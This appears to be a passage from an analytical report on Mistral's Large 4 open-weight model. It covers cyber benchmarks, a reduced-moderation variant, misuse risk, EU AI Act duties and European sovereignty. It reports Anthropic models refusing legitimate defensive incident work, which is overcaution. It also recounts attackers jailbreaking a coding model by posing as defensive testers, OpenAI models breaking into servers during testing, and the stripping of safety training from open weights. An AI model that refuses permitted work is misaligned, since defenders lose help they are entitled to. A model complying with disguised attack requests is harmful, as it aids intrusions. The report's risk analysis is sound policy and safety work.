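Booz Allen also has a public test, the Cyber Weapon Index, released before Large 4. One of its two parts, Sanabria explains, scores models on finding vulnerabilities, but nothing connects it to the internal benchmark. The accompanying report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), argues that assessments should cover the whole system, including the harness, the tools and how much the AI may do by itself. By that standard, the firm's comment on Large 4 leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret the result.

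Mistral says that in its own testing the model was useful for analysing malware, deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, and writing rules that detect attacks. Mistral's description gives no measurements for these tasks.

### The Orange Cyberdefense agreement

Orange Cyberdefense, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Orange, runs security for other organisations. It has more than 3,300 specialists in 13 countries and had revenue of €1.3 billion in 2025. On 29 October, the day Mistral released the weights, Orange Cyberdefense announced that it had become Mistral's first European "design partner" among managed security providers.

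Orange Cyberdefense says it is getting early access to a variant of Large 4 "optimized for advanced cybersecurity workflows". It plans to gradually add AI systems based on the model to some of its services, starting with two areas. In penetration tests and technical audits, the model should help experts explore more attack scenarios. After an incident, it should speed up the analysis of the traces an intruder leaves and help reconstruct what happened.

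In return, Mistral gets feedback from Orange's work, which will help improve the model for security use. Orange Cyberdefense's chief executive, Hugues Foulon, speaks of an AI "trained by our experts". The press release doesn't specify what the feedback will contain. Customers may want to know, since incident records can reveal a lot about a company's weaknesses.

Orange promises to control who has access, record what the system does, test the model's security, and have people supervise it. Experts remain responsible for all critical actions. Orange doesn't define "critical", but in a penetration test the term should at least cover anything that could disrupt a customer's running systems.

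The models will run on computers in Europe. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) notes that this matters for organisations with confidential material such as event logs and details of unfixed vulnerabilities.

Orange calls its choice of technology "agnostic", meaning it will use products from suppliers other than Mistral where they suit a customer better. Boursorama reports that the Mistral partnership is Orange's first with a developer of large AI models and that others could follow. Le Monde Informatique reported on 30 October that the companies had announced no launch date or timetable for the new services.

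The published benchmarks are weak evidence of how well the model will do this work. The Cyber Index tests how well models find and patch flaws when they have the source code, and doesn't yet include incident response. Penetration testers often work without the source code, and Large 4 did badly in BB Arena's test, which doesn't provide it. The specialised variant could be considerably better, and an expert directing the model can make up for some of its weaknesses. Orange therefore has good reason to test the variant thoroughly before selling services based on it, which LeMagIT reports it intends to do.

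### Is this the version with reduced moderation?

Mistral described the version for its selected partners as "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Orange Cyberdefense may be getting that version under another name. It is a large security company with early access, and its penetration testers need a model that doesn't refuse their requests.

But the two descriptions differ. Mistral described the same model with different moderation, which could just mean looser filters around it. Orange describes an optimised variant, which sounds more like a model with extra training. Mistral had also said in October that Large 4 would be the basis for a new generation of specialised models. Mistral offered the reduced-moderation version for testing in the weeks before it released the weights, while Orange's agreement began on the day of the release. Orange doesn't mention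 moderation in its press release.

The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that they are the same model. Orange's variant probably has looser restrictions than the public one, because it would otherwise be awkward to use for penetration testing, but that is an inference from its intended use. Maier reports that the reduced-moderation version is not part of the open release. If Orange is using that version or a specially trained one, its results won't show how well the downloadable model performs.

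## Does publishing a model with strong hacking skills help attackers?

Publishing Large 4 probably helps some attackers, but for now it adds little to what they can already do with Chinese open-weight models. The long-term effect is harder to judge because nobody can withdraw the weights and Mistral has published little about how it tested the model for misuse.

Attack and defence use largely the same skills. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 agents to run automated penetration tests on their own applications. The same agents could examine someone else's application without permission.

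### Mistral's case for publishing

Mistral argues that closed models refuse legitimate defensive work, that defenders can lose access to them during an incident, and that attackers get round the refusals anyway.

The best evidence on refusals comes from Hugging Face, the site that hosts the Large 4 weights. Nolan reports that OpenAI models broke into its servers during testing in July 2026. Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety guardrails led them to refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM. This shows that refusals can hinder defenders, even at a company that knows AI well. But the team found a usable open model three months before Large 4 was released.

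In June, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. Mistral warns about the narrower case of losing a model in the middle of an attack, but investigating a serious break-in can easily take three weeks.

Mistral says attackers increasingly "jailbreak" closed models, tricking them into doing things their developers trained them to refuse. It gives no figures, but one case is well documented. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing.

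That case supports Mistral's point about refusals, but it also shows what a closed provider can do when refusals fail. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and notified the victims. It couldn't have done any of this if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, doesn't deny that attackers will use AI too. According to Begeek's *Avec Le Chonk, Mistral place le contrôle des données au premier plan* (2026), his answer is to give defensive tools to as many people as possible, as quickly as possible. He calls security a hard but solvable problem.

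### What does Mistral give up?

Mistral can watch for misuse on its own API, but not on downloaded copies. Stock told Nolan that once the weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as an advantage for customers, but it also means that Mistral can't cut off criminals.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training, as Maier points out.

Attackers still face a few practical obstacles. The compressed version needs four data-centre GPUs, which cost roughly $20 an hour at the cheaper rental companies. That would deter casual attackers but not an organised extortion group. The rental company could cut off a customer it caught attacking others, but it would normally see only network traffic, not the customer's prompts.

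Under the licence, hosting companies need Mistral's permission to sell access to the model, so Mistral could require them to monitor for misuse. This would protect against people who want to misuse the model cheaply through an ordinary account, but anyone planning a crime can ignore the licence.

In August, Mistral also released a separate safety filter called Shieldstral, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe. A company that runs Large 4 for its staff or customers could use Shieldstral to check requests and answers, but an attacker with a private copy of Large 4 would leave it out.

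### How did Mistral test the model before release?

Mistral spent the 23 days between the preview and the release testing the reduced-moderation version with security companies, vetted partners and state authorities. Testing that version was sensible, because when a model refuses requests, testers can't see how much it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

The tests were less informative because Mistral was still training the model while they ran. The model's score on terminal work rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks, so a tester who finished in the first week had examined a noticeably weaker agent than the one Mistral published. The change may have mattered less for finding and patching flaws, since the Cyber Index score rose by only one point.

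Mistral had also promised, before the tests were over, to publish the weights by the end of the month. Its preview post doesn't mention any result that would have made it delay or cancel the release. Developers who take the risk seriously can decide in advance which results would stop a release, such as the model being able to break into a well-defended network without help.

The tests also had a commercial purpose. Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026), a Reuters report, says that testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance. Feedback about what a model does badly is useful, but collecting it is different from trying to find out how much damage the model could do.

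Mistral's preview post and the reports by Franzen and Reuters don't name the state authorities. The French technology site Goodtech, in *Mistral Large 4* (2026), lists Cisco, Cloudflare and Orange Cyberdefense as early adopters. Their adoption suggests that large security companies find the model useful, but it is little evidence of whether they, or anyone else, consider it safe to publish.

### What does a refusal rate of 96.6% mean?

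Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. The last column shows how many of 1,000 such requests each model would fail to refuse:

| Model | Refusal rate | Not refused, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | 96.6% | 34 |
| Large 4 preview | 95% | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 130 |
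| Gemma-4-31B | 84% | 160 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 490 |

The requests are the cyber-related prompts from three public tests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, of which ten are about malware and hacking. StrongREJECT has 313 but no separate cyber category. AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks that require the model to use tools to do something harmful, and cybercrime is one of its 11 categories.

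The cyber part of each test is therefore probably small, and Mistral doesn't give the number of prompts with its chart. If there were 100 in total, the top models' scores would each have a standard error of about two points. The differences between Large 4, its preview and Kimi K3 could then easily be due to chance. The lead over GLM-5.3 would probably be real, and the lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro certainly would.

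On a hosted service, a high refusal rate stops many careless or inexperienced people, and each refusal gives the provider a reason to look at the account. But persistent users can keep trying. If each request had a 3.4% chance of getting through, someone who sent 20 different ones would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. That answer might be useless, since "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" found that tricks for avoiding refusals often make a model's answers worse.

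The test prompts also tend to be openly harmful, while real attackers have good reason to hide their purpose. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Mistral's chart has no separate result for jailbreaking attempts, so it is hard to tell how Large 4 would do under the same conditions.

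Mistral measured refusals on the weights as published, so none of these figures applies to modified copies. The model learned to refuse in training, and if someone has trained that behavior away, the modified model might refuse 5% of the same requests or none. Maier makes the same objection to Mistral's figures.

An open-weight release is better judged by how much harm a modified copy could do. OpenAI tried to estimate this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes how OpenAI built copies meant to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These copies still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling, which contributed to the decision to publish.

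That approach has limits too, because outsiders may later find better ways to improve the model. But it gives a rough estimate of the worst case, which a refusal rate can't do. The reduced-moderation version Mistral gave its partners would have been a good starting point for a similar study of Large 4.

### Has anyone misused it?

Mistral reported signs of misuse when it released the weights, but accounts of its statement differ. Maier writes that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in the requests people sent to the hosted model. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reports in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (2026) that Mistral noticed Large 4 could help with real attacks, but that the model refused the attempts on live targets that Mistral observed.

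Both accounts can be true if people tried to use the model against real systems and it refused. In that case, the guardrails worked at least some of the time. But Mistral could only count the attempts it recognised, and an attack can look like an ordinary security test, so some attacks may have succeeded without being noticed.

Neither account gives the number of attempts, the kind of target or the way Mistral found them. With these details, outsiders could tell whether the attempts came from a few curious users or from criminals making a serious effort.

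Mistral is still adjusting the guardrails, but misuse will likely become harder for it to detect. During the preview, ordinary developers could use the model only through Mistral. Now they can also use it through other hosts or on their own machines. If an attacker used a private copy, Mistral would probably find out only if investigators recovered the software or someone identified the model from a victim's logs.

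### How much does this release add?

The usual way to judge an open release is by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out this approach and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made the comparison.

The comparison suggests that releasing Large 4 adds only a small risk. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro both score higher on the Cyber Index. In BB Arena's test without source code, which is closer to an outside attack on a company, DeepSeek's model solved seven times as many exercises as Large 4 and cost far less.

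An attacker choosing on ability and price would therefore have little reason to pick Large 4. Its refusals would be another reason to look elsewhere, though it is unclear how often the two strongest rivals, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, refuse. Mistral's refusal chart omits both and shows the older DeepSeek V4 Pro instead.

Independent results make Large 4 look less impressive than Mistral's marketing does, but they also make its release look less risky. Stock told Nolan that the model was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". If he were right, publishing it would give attackers something they didn't have before.

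One good objection to relying on marginal risk is that a second model can be useful even if it is weaker than the first. Suppose two models can each find 40 of the 100 flaws in a program. The second adds nothing if it finds the same 40, but it finds about 24 more if their successes are independent. Because an agent that fails a task usually fails it again, trying a different model may well work better than running the same one twice.

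Another objection is that every developer can say its model is only slightly better than the last open one, yet after ten such releases attackers have much better tools. The AI Security Institute's July results suggested that open models were about four months behind closed ones on narrow cyber tasks. If that gap holds, open models will soon have abilities that closed developers now restrict.

The comparison also holds only if the rival models stay available. Stock told Nolan that Chinese models could become subject to export controls. If new Chinese models stopped appearing, Large 4 and its successors would matter more to both attackers and defenders. The effect would be gradual because existing copies of the Chinese models would remain in circulation.

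If attackers gain little from the release because strong open models already exist, many defenders gain little for the same reason, as Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model shows. The release mainly benefits organisations that cannot or will not use Chinese models. These could include many European public authorities and banks, so the benefit may still be considerable.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

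Stock's argument for spreading the tools quickly depends on defenders using them first. Attackers with Large 4 will find much less if a software company has already used the model to find and fix the flaws it can detect, but they may find those flaws first if the company waits.

Large 4's dependence on source code gives companies with private software an advantage over attackers, because they can show the model their code and outsiders normally can't. Defenders of open-source software don't have this advantage, since everyone has the code.

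Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the fix. Until then, the update can even help attackers, who may discover the flaw by comparing the new version with the old one. A web service can update all its servers in an afternoon, but a hospital may run an old medical device for years. Wide access to a model like Large 4 is therefore likely to help organisations that update quickly and harm those that don't.

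### What does the EU AI Act require?

At an estimated 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, Large 4's training probably exceeded the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will
- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
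- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

These duties come on top of those for all general-purpose models, which include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The open-source exemption doesn't help Mistral, because it doesn't cover the duties for systemic risk and Large 4's licence probably rules it out anyway.

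Mistral could also argue, as the Act allows, that Large 4 poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Large 4 is clearly behind the best closed ones. The Commission can reject the argument, and may decide that this gap matters less than the fact that nobody can recall the weights. If it accepted the argument, the extra duties would no longer apply.

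In 2025 Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally before the model goes on the market. The preview probably counted as putting Large 4 on the market, since customers could pay to use it through the API. If so, the report was due around 6 October, when the three weeks of testing had barely begun.

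Under the code, tests should also reflect what realistic attackers could get out of a model. For an open-weight model, that should include attackers who modify the weights, so measuring how often the original model refuses would not be enough.

Some of the duties fit open weights poorly. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them. A developer can't track incidents involving copies it doesn't know about, so it has to rely on reports from victims, researchers and the police. Under the Commission's guidelines, responsibility for a modified copy moves to the person who changed it only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Large 4, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

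The Act as adopted lets the Commission enforce these rules from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That makes Large 4 one of the first large European models released since enforcement became possible.

### What has Mistral published about safety?

Mistral's public evidence on the safety of Large 4 consists mainly of the refusal chart, a short description of the pre-release testing and the statement about misuse, because the promised technical report had not been published at release. A report to the AI Office might not add to the public evidence, because the code requires signatories to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

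The most useful results Mistral could add are those from the version with reduced moderation. It could publish how often that version broke into realistic practice networks, how much human help it needed and how it compared with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without describing any working attacks. Outside researchers have the weights and can measure some of this themselves, but they would have to pay for the hardware and couldn't see how people used the model during the preview.

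## How far does the model make Europe independent in AI?

Large 4 gives European organisations a capable model that nobody can take away once they have downloaded it. It does much less to make Europe as a whole independent, because Mistral trains and runs its models on American chips and raises much of its money outside Europe, and its models are still well behind the best closed ones.

### What does Mistral mean by sovereign AI?

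Mistral's September 2026 announcement of a €3 billion funding round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, defines sovereign AI as control over four things: data that stays inside the organisation, models the customer can customise, private and predictable computing capacity, and finished systems the customer can control and audit.

Nothing in this definition has to be European. A Japanese bank that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers would meet it. Mistral makes a separate claim about origin when it describes Large 4 as "forged in Europe". Both claims are easier to check as five questions, and most of the answers depend on how a customer gets the model:

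| | Large 4 on the customer's servers | Large 4 through Mistral's API | Claude through Anthropic's API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the developer train it? | Europe | Europe | Outside Europe |
| Who runs the servers? | The customer | Mistral | Anthropic or its suppliers |
| Whose law applies? | The customer's country | Mainly French and EU law | Mainly US law, plus EU data protection law |
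| Who can withdraw access? | Nobody, for an existing copy | Mistral | Anthropic |
| Who can change the model? | The customer | Mistral | Anthropic |

The option in the first column gives the most control. Mistral's August announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), says most customers run the company's models in their own data centres or cloud environments. That may be less common with Large 4, which needs far more hardware than most of Mistral's models.

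### What did the June export-control order show?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Companies that had built products or internal tools on these models had to use something else for those 19 days.

A company that runs Large 4 on its own servers doesn't face this risk. The US government could perhaps order Hugging Face, an American company, to take the files down, but existing copies would still work. Keeping a spare copy is easy, since the 8-bit version takes up 1.06 TB and downloads in about two and a half hours over a gigabit connection. Finding hardware at short notice is harder, because if another order cut off a popular model, many companies would try to rent GPUs in the same week.

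Customers of Mistral's API depend on a French company, so an order to an American developer wouldn't affect them, but customers who use Large 4 through Microsoft Foundry still depend on an American provider.

Large 4 is also well behind the best closed models, so it would be a much weaker substitute. A company that switched in an emergency could probably keep summarising documents and answering routine questions, but its coding agents would finish fewer tasks.

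### Which data centres does Mistral have?

Mistral says it trained Large 4 in its own European data centres and ran the preview on the same infrastructure, but it doesn't name a site. The most likely one is Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, which w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes as a training site.

Heise's *European AI Autonomy* puts the planned capacity there at 44 megawatts, with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs. According to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, seven banks provided $830 million to install, operate and maintain them. That is about $60,000 per GPU. Five of the banks are French, and the others are HSBC and Japan's MUFG.

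NVIDIA gives a different figure, 18,000 systems of the older GB200 type already in operation. These may be a separate cluster, since the bank loan was for the newer GB300. If so, the 3,800 GPUs that trained Large 4 were about 12% of the two clusters combined. If there is just one cluster, they were between a fifth and just over a quarter of it. The plans for Bruyères-le-Châtel imply 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, so the 3,800 GPUs would have needed about 12 MW at that rate.

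Mistral plans to grow quickly. StorageNewsletter's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter Partner to Build AI-focused Data Center in Sweden* (2026) describes its first site outside France, and the investment news site BeBeez reports plans for a much larger campus near Paris:

| Site | Size | Planned opening | Partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 44 MW | Second quarter of 2026 | Seven banks, as lenders |
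| Les Ulis, France | 10 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Probably Digital Realty |
| Borlänge, Sweden | €1.2 billion investment | 2027 | EcoDataCenter |
| Paris region | 1,400 MW | Possibly 2028 | Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX |

Mistral doesn't necessarily own the buildings that house its computers. *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* (Alsop, 2026) reports that the American property company Digital Realty will host a 10 MW cluster on its campus south of Paris. This is probably the Les Ulis site, because the reports on the two sites appeared four days apart and their details of size and location match. In Sweden, Mistral will install its computers in a data centre that EcoDataCenter designs, builds and operates.

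A landlord normally supplies the space, power and cooling and can't see what the servers are doing, so renting a building from an American company is much less risky than renting the servers from one.

### How European is the hosted service?

In its preview post, Mistral promised a European deployment that it "operates end-to-end, independently of other digital service providers and under European law". Its documentation lists separate API addresses for global, EU and US use. Mistral makes no promise about where it processes requests sent to the global address, so customers who want European processing have to choose the EU one.

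Mistral's *Regional inference* says the EU address uses data centres in the EU and in the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), so some requests may leave the EU. Mistral may also handle account details, billing and usage data elsewhere. Regional processing doesn't stop Mistral from storing prompts and answers, so customers with strict rules may need zero data retention as well.

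Using the EU address costs 10% more, which raises the price of the coding task in the cost section from $0.74 to $0.81. The EU address also lacks batch processing, so sorting an archive of 100,000 documents would cost $277, compared with $126 through the global address with the batch discount. Mistral's Agents and Files features aren't available either, so a bank that wants its payment agent to use the EU address would probably have to run the harness itself and store the session on its own servers.

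In August, Mistral also said it might transfer some data to subcontractors outside the chosen region, with safeguards. Such a service would not be independent of all other digital providers. The deployment Mistral promised for Large 4 may have stricter terms, so a customer who needs full independence should have it written into the contract.

European law applies to Mistral as a French company, but US law may apply too because Mistral offers processing in American data centres. US law can require companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control abroad, though it is less clear how far this applies to data that a French company holds in France. The cloud company nopex points out that storing data in Europe doesn't by itself give customers control over software updates or make it easy to switch providers.

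### What still depends on other countries?

Chips are the biggest gap, because Europe has no equivalent to Nvidia's AI chips. At a conference in June, Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, said that "today it's really about getting control where we can" (Fortune, 2026).

A US rule issued in January 2025 would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including Poland and more than a dozen other EU members. It exempted France and Sweden, and the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. If a future rule cut off France, Mistral could keep using its existing GPUs for years, and would have enough to train another model of Large 4's size. But it couldn't add more, and would soon fall further behind developers that could.

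Besides supplying chips, Nvidia is a shareholder in Mistral, offers Large 4 through its own service and is a partner in the planned campus near Paris. Replacing it would therefore take more than finding another chip supplier. Large 4 can also run on chips from AMD, but AMD is American too.

Europe has some influence over the chip industry through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the advanced lithography machines needed to produce leading-edge chips. Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025) reported that ASML had also become Mistral's main shareholder, with about 11%. ASML's position could help Europe in a trade dispute, but it doesn't give Mistral another source of AI chips.

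South Korea's Samsung Electronics led Mistral's September 2026 funding round, and the American investors included BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz, Salesforce Ventures and Nvidia. Their investment doesn't necessarily give them control of the company. The round raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so its investors together bought at most about 14% of Mistral. France can also block a non-European takeover of a company that develops AI. Mistral's announcement doesn't disclose the shareholders' voting rights, which would show more about who controls the company.

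Mistral also relies on American companies to reach customers. Raconteur points out that Mistral sells its models through Microsoft, Google and Amazon while urging Europeans to move AI work off American infrastructure. Raconteur reasonably calls this a practical necessity rather than hypocrisy, since a smaller company has to sell where customers already are. Large 4's dependence on Hugging Face is easier to fix than the others, because Mistral could host the same files itself.

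### Why does Mistral also offer Chinese models?

Mistral lists GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside Large 4 in its documentation. According to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*, Mistral ran only its own models until August 2026. Mistral added GLM-5.4 on 2 December, the day Z.ai launched it, and presented it with Large 4 as an option for companies seeking sovereign AI.

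Running GLM-5.4, a Chinese model from Z.ai, on Mistral's own servers fits Mistral's definition of sovereignty, because prompts don't have to go to China and Z.ai can't switch the model off. The customer still has no European source for the next version. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, Mistral could keep offering GLM-5.4 but would have no successor to it.

Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) says the company serves GLM 5.2 "without Mistral modifications", so any political bias or hidden weakness from the original training would remain. Hosted models can also change quickly. According to the same page, Mistral introduced GLM 5.2 in August and deprecated it on 29 September, directing customers to GLM 5.3.

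*GLM-5.4 jetzt bei Mistral* (Schock, 2026) lists GLM-5.4 at $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.14 for cached input and $4.40 for output. Customers can use the EU address and zero data retention, and can pay by the token or reserve capacity. At these prices, the same coding task would cost $1.48, twice as much as on Large 4. Mistral presumably expects some customers to find the Chinese model worth the extra money.

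In August, Mistral charged the same price for GLM 5.2 as Z.ai did on its own API, judging by the prices in DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM 5.2 had an MIT licence, so Mistral needed no permission to host it. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* shows a custom licence, "glm-5.3", so hosting that model may require an agreement. It isn't publicly known whether Mistral pays Z.ai.

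### How does the training cluster compare with an EU gigafactory?

The European Commission wants to help build "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI models. Its April 2025 plan described centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Mistral used less than 4% of that number to train Large 4.

With the same chips and efficiency, a gigafactory could repeat the 60-day training run in a little over two days. In practice it would take longer, because larger clusters lose more time to communication and hardware failures. A more realistic use would be to train a much larger model or to let many companies and universities work at once.

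At 3.2 kilowatts per chip, a gigafactory would need about 320 MW. That is more than the 200 MW that NVIDIA says Mistral plans to have across Europe by 2027. In August, Mistral announced a plan for up to 1,000 MW by 2030, enough for roughly three gigafactories. To finance it, Mistral is asking companies to commit to buying capacity for several years, in what it calls European Compute Units.

More computing centres would address Europe's shortage of capacity, but would increase its purchases from Nvidia unless they used other chips. Capacity may not be the only obstacle to good European models, since Mistral trained Large 4 on a fairly small cluster and got close to the leading Chinese models at coding.

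### What do officials, customers and critics think?

Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) describes Mistral's strategy as a bet that sovereignty can win customers in a race between the United States and China. European public institutions have invested in Mistral. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the September funding round, as the European Commission's. The government of Luxembourg also invested.

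Olivier Sichel, head of the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, said in Mistral's August announcement that "innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe". A European AI company can't meet that standard while it relies on chips from Nvidia, a US company.

Customers quoted in the same announcement spoke in more practical terms. Luis Maroto, chief executive of the travel technology company Amadeus, said that capacity, control over deployment and continuity are becoming more important to all businesses. Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping company CMA CGM, praised Mistral's technology and its work on tailored systems but didn't mention sovereignty. The chief executive of ASML, a major Mistral shareholder and so hardly a neutral judge, also endorsed the plan.

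Critics mostly accept that Mistral offers more control than closed providers, but question how much more. Le Recul found the claim that Large 4 is sovereign from end to end only partly accurate. KIberblick called the model open and European, but not in the lead.

Public buyers have good reasons to consider Large 4, because they often have strict rules on data and Mistral trained the model on text in all 24 official EU languages. Smaller countries should still test it in their own language.

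Luxembourg's partnership with Mistral, signed in June 2025, involves the prime minister and the ministries for defence, digitalisation and research, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. By March 2026, the government was presenting it as central to the country's technological sovereignty. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026.

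Both agreements predate Large 4, and no published public contract appears to name the model. The lack of such contracts is weak evidence of how many authorities use it, because the licence lets a ministry download the model and run it for its own staff without signing anything with Mistral.
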